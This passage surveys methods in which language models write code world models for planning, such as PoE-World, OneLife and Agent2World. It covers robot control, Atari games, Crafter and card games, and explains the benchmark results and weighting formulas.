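However, a program can correctly model an event that is missing from the record. In another run, GPT-4 received ten trajectories that all ended in failure. Its program still predicted the reward for victory correctly, because the description had stated the rule. But testing a program against such a record cannot reveal a mistake about an event the record does not contain. A program can therefore pass a test with perfect accuracy and still lose games, as Aguilar Martín (2026) found in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*.

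### High returns from poor programs

Some robot tasks show the opposite pattern, with low accuracy but high returns. GPT-4 Turbo's programs from GIF-MCTS had an accuracy of 0.42 and a return of 0.88 in Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target. In Ant, where a four-legged robot has to walk, the figures were 0.33 and 0.69. One possible reason is that accuracy counts a slightly wrong prediction the same as a very wrong one, so a program whose numbers are all slightly off can score poorly and still rank the actions correctly.

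That cannot explain the Ant program that the paper prints. GPT-4's code adds random noise to the old state instead of simulating the physics. The action affects only the reward, and the program penalizes effort, so the best plan is to move as little as possible. The real task also rewards the robot for every step it stays upright, while random play wastes effort and risks a fall. Keeping still probably earned much of the 0.69.

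*VisualPatchWorld* checks for this kind of misleadingly good result by running the planner with a null program, which returns every state unchanged and so contains no information about the actions. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the planner still succeeded 69.2 per cent of the time, because its first candidate plan was already sensible. A world model's contribution should therefore be measured as the improvement over that success rate.

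### Physics in sixty lines

Continuous values alone don't make an environment hard to model. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the state is four continuous numbers. GPT-4 Turbo's program predicted every recorded transition, since a few textbook formulas describe the motion and the whole program is about 60 lines long. Acrobot, a pair of swinging rods joined end to end, has discrete actions like CartPole, but accuracy there was only 0.53.

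Most of the robots run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how connected parts move together and push against the ground. The programs have no access to MuJoCo and would have to reproduce its results in plain Python. The Humanoid robot's state contains 376 numbers, and a sample program for it has 68 lines.

The scores suggest that many of these programs captured little physics. Five of the twelve programs that GIF-MCTS with GPT-4 Turbo wrote for continuous environments had an accuracy of 0.33 or 0.34, about what a program would score if it correctly predicted only that the episode continues. The InvertedPendulum program had an accuracy of 0.66 and a return of 0.08. That accuracy fits a program that predicts the reward and the ending correctly but never the next state.

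Small errors also grow as the planner looks further ahead, because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. In the continuous environments, the planner looks 100 steps ahead. If a program gets an acceleration slightly wrong, the error in position grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so after 100 steps it is thousands of times as large as after one.

Newer language models have not removed the difficulty. *VisualPatchWorld* reran GIF-MCTS, WorldCoder and four other methods on four different control tasks, using three recent models. With the three models, GIF-MCTS succeeded in an average of 20, 20 and 44 per cent of attempts, and WorldCoder in 33, 53 and 44 per cent. The null program succeeded in 23 per cent and the true simulator in 96 per cent. Of the 72 programs the six methods produced, 27 gave the planner no way to rank actions because they failed to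 load, crashed or ignored the action.

*VisualPatchWorld* addresses this by dividing the work between a language model and a numerical optimizer. The language model writes six programs with different structures and leaves constants such as arm length unset. The optimizer fits the constants to the recorded data, and the method keeps the program with the lowest error over five-step predictions on separate data. For the arm with two joints, Qwen3.5 proposed the correct geometry, and the optimizer found both lengths to within 3 per cent. Qwen3-Coder never proposed that geometry unaided, and no choice of constants could compensate, so success stayed at 16 per cent, the same as for the null program. Success rose to 84 per cent when the prompt included 24 general mechanisms from mechanics that Qwen3-Coder had written beforehand.

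After further rounds of revision using pre-tested physics routines and limits detected in the data, Qwen3.5's programs averaged 92 per cent across the four tasks. The arm was another case in which a rare event mattered. Two programs had the same law and nearly the same constants, but only one stopped the elbow at its limit of about 2.8 radians. Without the limit, the planner chose angles that the real arm cannot reach. Adding it to the other program raised that program's success to the level of the true simulator but barely changed its prediction error, because the recorded arm seldom came near the limit.

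### Testing a program by playing it

*AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) raised the benchmark scores by splitting the job among several language models with tools. One searches the web for details missing from the description, and a second writes the program. A third writes unit tests, small automatic checks of the code. A fourth plays the program like a game and reports faults, such as a goal it cannot reach. The second agent then revises the program, for up to three rounds. The system needs no recorded trajectories.

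All the scores below come from the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

| Method | Discrete: accuracy | Discrete: return | Continuous: accuracy | Continuous: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GIF-MCTS with web research | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Agent2World | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

On the discrete environments, Agent2World and GIF-MCTS are almost equally accurate, but their returns differ widely. When Hu and colleagues removed the agent that plays the program, discrete accuracy fell by only 0.03, while return fell by 0.26. Removing the web researcher lowered accuracy by 0.04 and return by 0.39. Part of the researcher's contribution may be specific to this benchmark, because its environments are well known. Hu and colleagues blocked the sites that host the original code, but other pages may describe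 it closely.

The feedback first removed formal errors, such as functions with the wrong number of arguments. After one round, the most common error was code that got the environment's dynamics wrong. Results remained weak in environments with continuous physics, where the return was 0.31, slightly above the 0.26 that GIF-MCTS had reached with GPT-4 Turbo.

For such tasks, it may be better not to use a world model. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes part of a controller, a program that turns the robot's current state directly into an action. The language model chooses which quantities the controller uses, such as a joint's angle or a regular rhythm for walking. A random search then fits the numbers that convert these quantities into forces. The search requires many trial episodes in the environment, whereas the benchmark's record usually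 has at most 1,000 steps.

The controllers beat planners with synthesized world models on nine of ten MuJoCo tasks. On six, they also beat a planner that had the true simulator, which is equivalent to a perfect world model. A normalized return of 1 is therefore not the highest possible score. It means only that a particular planner did as well with the program as it would have with the true environment.

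## PoE-World: hundreds of small weighted programs for Atari games

WorldCoder accepts a program only if it reproduces every recorded transition. No deterministic program can do this once the same action in the same state has had two different outcomes, as with the jamming lock in the corridor. The language model then keeps rewriting the program until it runs out of requests.

A more detailed state can lead to a worse result. Suppose a ball also rolls about in the corridor, so no two attempts look exactly alike. A language model that has to explain the jam can now write a rule that the lock jams when the ball is in cell 2. The program passes the test because it has memorized the record, but the rule is false, and the next jam will require another one. The program still does not represent the lock as unreliable.

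The alternative is to score a program by the probability it gives to what happened. Suppose the lock opened in nine recorded attempts and jammed in one. A program that gives the lock a 0.9 probability of opening assigns these ten outcomes a joint probability of $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039. A program that uses 0.5 assigns them about 0.001, and one in which the lock always opens assigns them 0, because it rules out the jam. The highest-scoring program is now the one that matches the observed frequency, and it doesn't need a false condition about the ball to explain the jam.

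Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used this kind of score to learn world models for two Atari games. In their conference slides, they recommend such a score even for deterministic environments. A video game is too complex for a learned program to reproduce exactly, and an exact-match test gives no credit for a nearly correct prediction.

### From small rules to one prediction

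PoE stands for "product of experts", where each expert is a small program that describes one regularity. Learning starts from a short recording of play. A tool called OCAtari turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. GPT-4o receives text descriptions of short stretches of play, such as the player touching a ladder and the player's vertical velocity then changing to −4.

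Ten separate modules prompt the language model, each about a different aspect of the game, such as how objects move by themselves or when they appear and disappear. One module shows GPT-4o a single transition and asks for four possible reasons for a change. It then asks for a Python function for each reason. In simplified form, one of the resulting rules for jumping is:

```python
def jump(objects, action):
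    if action == "FIRE":
        for player in objects["player"]:
            if any(player.touches(p) for p in objects["platform"]):
                player.velocity_y = -6        # negative means upwards
```

The language model writes ordinary deterministic code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues presume this is because its training data contained far more of that than of probabilistic programs. PoE-World then converts each rule into probabilities. It adds noise so that the value the rule sets gets most of the probability and every other value gets a little. Anything the rule does not set gets a uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely. For example, the jumping rule gives uniform distributions for everything if the player is not touching a platform.

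To combine the rules, PoE-World multiplies their distributions:

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})\ \propto\ \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $o_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are all observations and actions so far, $p_i$ is the distribution from rule $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that rule's weight. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

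Suppose an object can move left or right. Rule A gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2, and has a weight of 1. Rule B gives left 0.4 and right 0.6, and has a weight of 0.5. The product for left is $0.8 \times 0.4^{0.5} \approx 0.506$, and for right it is $0.2 \times 0.6^{0.5} \approx 0.155$. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.77 for left and 0.23 for right, so Rule B has raised the probability of right from 0.2 to about 0.23. With a weight of 0, Rule B would have had no effect, because any positive number to the power of 0 is 1.

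The weights also let a deterministic rule represent how often something happens. Suppose a lock jams one time in ten, and the rule "unlocking opens the door" gives probabilities of 0.99 for open and 0.01 for locked once noise is added. A weight of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the predicted chance of a jam is much too low. Lowering the weight to about 0.48 changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, which matches the lock.

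PoE-World fits the weights with a standard optimizer that maximizes the log probability of the recorded observations. A penalty keeps the weights small, and PoE-World removes any rule whose weight falls below 0.01. When the agent has collected more data, the language model writes more rules and the optimizer refits the weights.

This makes errors easier to correct than in one long program. WorldCoder's language model has to find the faulty line and change it without breaking the rest, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In PoE-World, a bad rule loses its weight. Keeping rules that rarely apply also does little harm under the formula, because a rule that doesn't apply gives a uniform distribution, which multiplies every value by the same amount and cancels out. However, *One Life to Learn* (2025), whose own rules apply only when their preconditions hold,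 attributes noisy predictions in complex environments to these irrelevant rules.

### Independence, constraints and history

A screen with many objects has far too many possible next states to calculate a probability for each. PoE-World therefore treats every feature of every object, such as the ball's horizontal velocity, as independent of the others once the history is known. It can then scale each feature's probabilities separately:

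$$P(\text{feature } f \text{ takes the value } v\mid h)=\frac{\prod_i q_{i,f}(v\mid h)^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{u} \prod_i q_{i,f}(u\mid h)^{\theta_i}}$$

$h$ is the history of observations and actions, and $q_{i,f}$ is the distribution that rule $i$ gives for feature $f$. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible values $u$ of that feature, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole next state is the product of the probabilities of its features. With ten features that have twenty possible values each, normalizing each feature separately requires summing over 200 values in total, instead of about ten trillion combinations.

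The drawback is that the rules cannot represent which outcomes occur together. Suppose a ball starts moving either up and to the left or down and to the right, with equal chances. The model learns that up and down are equally likely, as are left and right. It then gives each of the four diagonals a probability of a quarter, so half of the total probability goes to directions the ball never takes.

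Hard constraints remove some impossible states. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the two games, the player climbs ladders and ropes and jumps over skulls to reach a key. PoE-World's rules capture a general downward path but not the exact physics of landing, so a prediction can leave the player's feet slightly inside the floor. The language model therefore writes constraints, such as that the feet line up with the top of a platform or that the body lines up with the centre of a ladder. PoE-World gives a probability of 0 to any state that satisfies none of them. Requiring all of them would be too strict, because a player climbing down a ladder overlaps the platform the ladder is attached to.

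With the constraints, the agent reached the key in five of nine attempts, compared with two of nine without them. The share of next observations the model predicted correctly hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.31. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suspect that the constraints keep wrong predictions good enough for a long plan without making them correct. Nine attempts are too few to rule out luck, though the result resembles that of the arm in *VisualPatchWorld*, where a limit on the elbow barely affected prediction error but greatly improved planning.

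PoE-World also has to handle things the screen does not show, such as how long the player has been falling. Autumn's algorithm invented a hidden variable in such cases. PoE-World instead gives each rule the whole history as input, so a rule about dying from a fall can count the frames. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, but a new hidden variable would change the inputs and outputs of every rule, and the language model would have to revise them all. With the history, the language model can add one rule without changing the others.

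### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues recorded a demonstration of less than a minute of play for each game (under 1,000 frames). The recordings show how objects behave rather than how to win, and the one for *Montezuma's Revenge* contains no rewards. The agent then trained for at most 3,000 steps.

The PoE-World paper also introduces an altered version of each game, for which the agent received no new demonstration. Altered *Pong* has three balls and three opponents. Altered *Montezuma's Revenge* stacks three copies of the lower part of the first room, so the player has to jump over more skulls and climb more ladders.

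In *Pong*, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, picking up the key earns 100 points.

| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
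| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's agent still loses at *Pong*, by about 21 points to 9. PPO needs more than a million steps to overtake it, but after 20 million steps PPO wins easily and also does far better than PoE-World in the altered version. For the altered games, PPO started from a network already trained for 20 million steps on the original, but it was still well behind PoE-World after another 100,000 steps. PoE-World's rules transferred more readily because they refer to kinds of object, so a rule for how a ball bounces off a paddle applies to three balls as well as to one.

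In *Montezuma's Revenge*, only PoE-World's agent reached the key, but the comparison with PPO is uneven. Reaching the key takes at least 100 actions, and with eight possible actions at each step, there are $8^{100}$ sequences of that length. PPO had to find the key by trial and error, without any reward along the way. PoE-World's planner was given the goal of touching the key and favored moves that brought the player closer to it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not learn a reward function or explore efficiently.

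The planner also splits the problem into smaller ones. It treats each contact, such as standing on a certain platform or holding a ladder, as a place on a map. It connects two places if a search inside the world model finds a way from one to the other, then looks for the shortest route to the key. If a connection fails in the real game, the planner removes it and the system updates the world model.

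The score of 100 does not reflect failed attempts. The planner is partly random, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran it three times on each initial world model and counted the repeats as part of training. The agent reached the key in five of nine attempts in the original game and four of nine in the altered one.

The comparison with WorldCoder is a better test of the world model, because both methods had the same demonstrations, the same planner and a budget of $20 for the language model. WorldCoder's program for *Montezuma's Revenge* had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the room and fire bullets, which do not exist in the game. On 1,000 frames of random play, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for PoE-World. Although PoE-World's model was wrong about two frames in three, it was good enough to find a route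 to the key.

A neural network can also be trained inside PoE-World's models. PPO normally took a million steps to do better than random play, but after training in the learned model first, it needed only 200,000 steps in the real game.

The method's main practical difficulty is preparing its inputs. OCAtari finds objects by reading the console's memory, and it makes mistakes. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game so that it detected every object and registered contact at the right moment. They say this made it infeasible to test all the Atari games. Learning the model took about eight hours per run, and most planning runs finished within another 24 hours, sometimes using around 100 processors.

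The model for *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines of code. Each rule is short enough to read, but a prediction also depends on the weights of all the other rules that apply. In their slides, Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that planning frame by frame is hard and that the method relies heavily on contact between clearly separate objects.

### Mind-Studio's comparison with the real game

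*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single deterministic program. A language model writes a small simulator of the game in one pass, using recorded transitions and a "skill file" that describes the objects, the actions and the fixed layout of the room. The system favours transitions with unusual events, such as an object disappearing, and lists only what changed in each so that more of them fit into the request. If more than one rule could apply, as when the player touches a ladder and a platform at once, the order of the rules in the program determines which one does.

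To test the program, Dong and colleagues compared it with the real game at every decision. They saved the game's state and held each available action for eight frames in both the program and the game. A prediction counted as correct only if the player ended at the same pixel. On the actions the planner then chose in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Mind-Studio was correct 48.7 per cent of the time and PoE-World 0.3 per cent.

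These figures greatly overstate the difference. Each agent took its own path through the game, so the two models were tested on different situations. When Dong and colleagues tested both on the same recorded states, Mind-Studio scored 51 per cent and PoE-World 42. On states from random play, which came from neither the recording nor the planner, the scores were 16 and 5 per cent. Mind-Studio also received the layout of the room in its skill file. Without that file, the same language model's single-step accuracy fell from 46 to 24 per cent. Exact-match scoring also favours a program that gives one answer over a model that spreads its probability over several nearby positions.

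PoE-World also had to work without its own planner, which did not finish an episode within the time limit of at most eight hours. Dong and colleagues gave every world model the same replacement, a language model that chooses an action based on the predicted result of each one.

With this planner, the agents using Mind-Studio and PoE-World both completed five of eight subgoals, the fifth of which is getting the key. An agent that took its predictions directly from a language model did the same, as did one that looked ahead in the real game. Perfect predictions would therefore not have helped, because the planner was the bottleneck. Mind-Studio's program had a much clearer advantage in the shooting game *Assault*, where it was correct for 98 per cent of the actions in random play, compared with 33 per cent for PoE-World. In *Alien*, PoE-World did better on the same test, with 23 per cent to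 Mind-Studio's 16 per cent.

Across all four games and five planners, Dong and colleagues found 56 pairs of world models that differed in accuracy on the chosen actions. The agent with the more accurate model did better in 16 cases, equally well in 28 and worse in 12. One reason they give is that a deterministic program cannot represent random enemy movements, so an action that looks safe in the simulation may still fail in the game.

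### Learning from video

PoE-World and Mind-Studio depend on a list of objects, which in practice comes from the console's memory. Even *VisualPatchWorld* by default reads positions from the simulator instead of images. *Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) starts from video alone. A neural network learns to recognize a game's recurring images, known as sprites, and places them on a grid. A search then builds a short list of if-then rules for each sprite, in a small language designed for old games.

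In a simplified *Pac-Man* with one ghost, the method learned that the ghost follows Pac-Man and changes form when Pac-Man eats a power pellet. It also learned that the pellet turns into Pac-Man when Pac-Man touches it, an odd rule that still makes the pellet disappear. Two of the four programs were correct. The other two failed because the ghost moves partly at random after it changes form, and the language can't express chance. Results were weaker in *River Raid*, where some objects were larger than a grid cell and others rarely appeared.

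The rules were short, averaging fewer than two conditions per sprite in *Pac-Man*, compared with 73 for an older method. But the older method's prediction errors were about as low, even though it had learned only to repeat the previous frame. The rules can describe how the rest of the game reacts to Pac-Man, but an agent could not use them to predict the effects of its own actions, because the videos don't record the player's key presses.

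Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026) added those actions in *From Watching to Playing*. Their system, PlaySmith, learns from screenshots and recorded inputs in eight browser games, including *Flappy Bird* and *Asteroids*. A vision-language model labels objects in the screenshots, and the system uses these labels to train a small detector. It then pairs each action with the movement that followed and uses a statistical test to identify which movements depend on the player's input. The language model uses these results to write a program that tracks hidden quantities such as velocities and timers.

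With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the programs averaged 0.835 out of 1 for predicting object positions one step ahead, compared with 0.304 for repeating the last frame. Without the records that pair actions with movements, the score fell to 0.536. Agents using the full programs had a normalized return of 0.30, where 0 is random play and 1 is a fixed controller with access to the game's internal state. The same language model's return was 0.10 when it chose every action itself from screenshots.

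GPT-6.1 Sol's programs had the highest return, 0.71, although its detector was the least accurate of the eight that Tong and colleagues compared. They conclude that the differences between language models came mainly from predicting how objects move, not from recognizing them. Errors still build up quickly. In *Flappy Bird*, only 44 per cent of the DeepSeek program's simulations were correct at all five steps. PlaySmith's programs predict a single next screen for each action, without the probabilities that PoE-World uses to represent chance.

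## OneLife: learning the rules of a random world from one episode

PoE-World makes probabilistic predictions, but the Atari games it learned are nearly deterministic, and each run began with a recorded demonstration. Khan, Prasad and colleagues set a harder problem in *One Life to Learn*. Their system, OneLife, must learn the rules of a survival game in which creatures move at random. It gets one episode, which ends if the player dies, and no goal or reward.

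### A survival game with a readable state

The game is a version of Crafter, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* as a simpler relative of *Minecraft*. Every episode takes place on a new map of 64 × 64 cells with grassland, lakes and caves. The player has to find food and water, sleep, fend off zombies and skeletons, and make tools. Some tools depend on others. For example, the player needs a pickaxe to mine stone, and has to stand near a table to make the pickaxe. In the original game, an agent sees only an image of the cells around it.

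Khan and colleagues rebuilt the game as Crafter-OO, which replaces the image with structured text describing the game's state. The text covers the player, every creature and the whole map, along with things a human player never sees, such as how long a zombie must wait before it can attack again. The transition function uses nothing outside this state.

The state includes the internal state of the random number generator, so in principle a deterministic program could predict every zombie's next step. Such a program would have to update the creatures in the same order as the game does, because they all draw from the same stream of random numbers. Khan and colleagues compare this to tracking every molecule in a gas. They want more general laws, which have to be probabilistic. For example, one law might say that zombies wander but chase a player who comes close.

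A language model plays the one episode. Its instructions describe what survival games usually contain, such as hostile creatures and tools that require materials, but leave out Crafter's exact rules. The model is told to trigger as many different effects as it can. It survived for 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random play.

### Laws that predict only part of the state

OneLife describes the game with many small programs called laws. Each law has a precondition, which is true or false for a given state and action, and an effect, which assigns probabilities to the new values of a few parts of the state and makes no prediction about the rest. For example, the law for mining stone applies when the player acts on a stone cell while carrying a pickaxe. Its effect adds one stone to the inventory and changes that cell of the map, but doesn't predict where the cows go. The planning language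 PDDL also uses preconditions and effects, but in its original form the effects are deterministic.

To write the laws, OneLife compares the states before and after every recorded step. For each part that changed, such as the inventory or the zombies, a language model receives both states, the action, a list of the differences and a small map. It writes one or more laws, each as narrow as possible. If the reason a creature moved is unclear, the model can write a law that spreads the probability over several positions. It may also write laws for rules that don't appear in the recording, such as a recipe that resembles a known one.

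Many of these laws are wrong, and some contradict each other. In one run, one law kept skeletons still while another let them move one cell in any direction. OneLife therefore gives each law a weight and combines the active laws with the same kind of weighted product as PoE-World.

### One step, two active laws

Khan and colleagues illustrate this with a step in which the player moves right and a zombie moves left. Separate laws cover the player's movement, the zombie's movement and changes to the inventory. The preconditions of the two movement laws hold, so one predicts the player's position and the other predicts the zombie's. The inventory law is inactive and doesn't affect the prediction.

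OneLife then adjusts the weights to make what happened more probable. Take a single value, such as the zombie's horizontal position. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the probability that law $i$ gives to the value $v$, let $p(v)$ be the combined prediction of all active laws, and let $v^*$ be the value that occurred. The effect of the weight $\theta_i$ on the log probability of $v^*$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(v^*)}{\partial \theta_i}=\log \phi_i(v^*)-\sum_v p(v)\log\phi_i(v).$$

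If this number is positive, raising the weight improves the prediction. Suppose the zombie law has a weight of 1 and gives a probability of 0.8 to moving left, 0.1 to staying and 0.1 to moving right, and no other law predicts this value. The formula gives +0.42 when the zombie moves left, which favours a higher weight, and −1.66 when it stays or moves right, which favours a lower one. If zombies in this situation really move left 80 per cent of the time, these effects cancel out on average and the weight stays at 1.

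The step in the example therefore affects the weights of both movement laws but not the inventory law's weight, because that law does not appear in the calculation.

In PoE-World, every rule contributes to the prediction of every part of the next state, and Khan and colleagues attribute noisy predictions to the irrelevant rules. They argue that leaving these rules out assigns credit more precisely. The formula only partly supports this, because a rule with an exactly uniform distribution has no effect on the prediction, and the derivative with respect to its weight is zero. Any gain in accuracy must come from something else, such as leaving out rules whose predictions are not quite uniform. Skipping irrelevant rules also saves computation, which matters when a state contains more than 100 values.

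### Scoring predictions about chance

Since an exact-match test would fail even a perfect model of this game, Khan and colleagues use two other measures.

The ranking measure mixes the true next state with false ones and checks how probable the model considers each. Eight small programs create the false states by breaking a rule. For example, a cow might jump to a distant cell, or the player might receive a sword after making a pickaxe. Each test has between 7 and 11 candidates, including the true state. The score is the mean reciprocal rank:

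$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of transitions and $r_i$ is the position of the true state in the $i$-th ranking. If a model ranks the true state first, second and fourth in three tests, its score is $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14)/3$, or about 0.58. Ranks of 2, 2 and 3 have the same average but score only about 0.44, because first place counts twice as much as second.

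The closeness measure counts the edits needed to turn the next state the model generates into the true one. If the player ends up in the right cell but with 8 health points instead of 9, that is one edit. The measure also penalizes a perfect model when events are random. If a zombie is equally likely to go left or right, the model will often pick the wrong side.

The results are averages over ten trials:

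| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's weight fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife ranks states more accurately than the other methods, but it ranks the true state first less than one time in five. WorldCoder does worse than guessing. Its deterministic program gives a probability of 0 to every state except the one it predicts, including the true state if the prediction misplaces even one zombie.

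The comparison with PoE-World tests only PoE-World's method of fitting weights. Piriyakulkij and colleagues wrote PoE-World's prompts for Atari games, so Khan and colleagues gave the baseline OneLife's recorded episode and laws instead. With these laws, PoE-World's fitted weights did worse than no fitted weights. OneLife beats the baseline by 0.128 in mean reciprocal rank, and the version without fitted weights beats it by 0.078. OneLife's own fitting therefore adds 0.05, but it doesn't bring the generated states any closer to the real ones.

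The edit counts are hard to interpret because most of the state stays the same from one step to the next. A program that returns the old state unchanged might also need few edits, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Twenty-three scenarios

The test transitions come from short scripted scenarios, each of which sets up one part of the game, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie. Ordinary play would seldom reach the rarer parts. OneLife had a higher mean reciprocal rank than the PoE-World baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios:

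| Kind of mechanic | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Collecting resources | 6 |
| Making tools | 6 |
| Eating and sleeping | 3 |
| Placing objects | 4 |
| Combat | 2 |
| Movement | 2 |

Khan and colleagues plot the score for each scenario, but in their discussion they do not identify the seven where OneLife failed to beat the baseline or explain why it failed. The total is also little evidence of how well OneLife handles chance, because most of the scenarios concern collecting, making or placing things, which mainly follow fixed rules. OneLife could have won 16 scenarios without winning any of the four on combat and movement.

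### Choosing between two plans

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the learned laws are good enough to compare plans. They wrote two plans for each of three tasks and ran every plan ten times, both in the real game and in OneLife's model.

| Task and measure | Plans compared | Real game | OneLife's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight zombies (damage per second) | Make a sword first / fight at once | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.03 / 1.67 |
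| Mine stone (stones collected) | Make a pickaxe first / mine at once | 3.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| Make swords (swords made) | Reuse one table / place a new table each time | 4.0 / 2.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |

The model predicted a better result for the better plan every time, even though some plans took more than 30 steps. This is compatible with its modest ranking scores, since a wrong prediction about a distant cow doesn't affect a plan to mine stone. It predicted the results exactly in the two tasks that depend on fixed recipes. In the task with random creatures, it overestimated the result of fighting immediately by two thirds.

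These tests are easy, since random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. People also wrote the plans, so no planner searched the model for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. An agent finds and exploits faulty rules through that kind of search.

Dong and colleagues later argue that mixtures of local rules are not a complete program that can run without the real environment. OneLife's tests address part of this objection, since its model ran for more than 30 steps by feeding each predicted state back into its laws.

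### A recipe without a table

One learned law covers making a stone pickaxe. When the player chooses that action while holding at least one piece of wood and one stone, the law removes one of each from the inventory and adds a stone pickaxe. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which presents a set of research tools for Crafter, lists the same ingredients. It also requires a table, which the learned law omits. A successful attempt shows that the ingredients disappear, but not which surrounding objects made the attempt possible.

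A planner that relied on this law might have the agent make the pickaxe far from any table. Lowering the law's weight would not fix this, because the same weight applies everywhere and lowering it would also weaken the prediction beside a table. OneLife would need another law that includes the missing condition. The sword-making task would not reveal the same gap in a law for swords, because in both of its plans the agent places a table before making any swords.

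Another law restores the player's health as long as it is below 20, but Hafner gives the maximum as 9. Full health in *Minecraft* is 20 points, so the language model may have used that number from its training data.

The learned law for zombies is deterministic. It moves every zombie near the player one cell closer, horizontally if possible and vertically once the two are in the same column. Zombies in the actual environment also move at random. OneLife can represent this randomness only by giving the law a suitable weight and combining it with other laws about zombies.

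### What one episode leaves out

OneLife needs someone to prepare a complete, readable state. Crafter-OO removes the need to recognize objects in images or remember what lies out of view. It also provides helper functions, such as one that returns the cell in front of the player, and names such as `make_stone_pickaxe` that hint at the rules. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem for simulated robots by learning the symbolic state itself. It also learns random processes that continue without the robot, such as water heating up.

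OneLife also shares PoE-World's independence assumption, so its simulations can include only some of the changes that should happen together. Making a stone pickaxe changes three values: the wood, the stone and the number of pickaxes. If the model gives each change a probability of 0.9, all three occur in only 73 per cent of simulations, because OneLife draws each value separately. In almost all the others, the player either gets a pickaxe without using all the required materials or loses materials without getting a pickaxe, and neither can happen in the game.

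*CASSANDRA* (2026) describes a system that avoids this assumption by learning which random quantities depend on one another, while ordinary code handles the deterministic parts. The learned dependencies improved planning in simulations of a coffee shop and a theme park. But someone has to specify in advance which quantities are random.

The hardest limit to overcome is having only one episode to learn from. According to Khan and colleagues, the language model that explores the game often fails to retain what it has learned and to work out what advanced tools require. A law for an iron pickaxe may therefore be a guess, based on simpler recipes or on the language model's prior knowledge of similar games. If the law's precondition never holds during the episode, the law is never active and keeps its initial weight, even if the recipe is false.

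## Card games and hidden states: chance written out in code

OneLife had to estimate from one episode how randomly its zombies move. Card games are easier in this respect because the probabilities are known from the start, since a shuffled deck makes every order equally likely. They are difficult because each player sees only some of the cards. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such games as Python programs that a planner can use.

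### Giving chance its own turn

The programs follow a convention from game theory, which treats dice rolls and shuffles as the moves of an extra player called chance. In the corridor, the action "unlock" would no longer change the lock. It would pass the turn to chance, which then makes one of two moves:

```python
def apply_action(state, action):
    s = dict(state)
    if action == "unlock":
        s["turn"] = "chance"             # the outcome is still open
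    elif action in ("opens", "jams"):    # moves only chance can make
        s["locked"] = (action == "jams")
        s["turn"] = "agent"
    return s
```

This function is deterministic because each move in each state leads to exactly one next state. An attempt that opened the lock and one that jammed it now contain different moves, so they no longer contradict each other. A program can again reproduce every transition, as long as the record includes the chance moves.

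Other functions in the program return whose turn it is, which moves are legal, what each player sees and what rewards they get. Lehrach and colleagues list the probabilities of chance's moves among the program's parts, but the function signatures they print show only the moves being returned, not their probabilities. A list of moves is enough to model a draw from a shuffled deck, where all cards are equally likely, but not a lock that jams one time in ten.

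The agent learns a game from its written rules and records of five games of random play. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the program, and the system turns each recorded step into unit tests. These compare the predicted state, observations, rewards and legal moves with the record, and catch crashes. Gemini then receives a failed test with its error message and repairs the code. A search like WorldCoder's chooses which draft to repair, with a limit of 500 attempts.

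Five of the ten games hide nothing from the players: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon and two that Lehrach and colleagues invented. For each of these, Gemini needed an average of between 2 and 17 calls to write a program that passed every test. The programs also correctly predicted at least 99.9 per cent of 10,000 transitions from other games.

### Sampling the hidden cards

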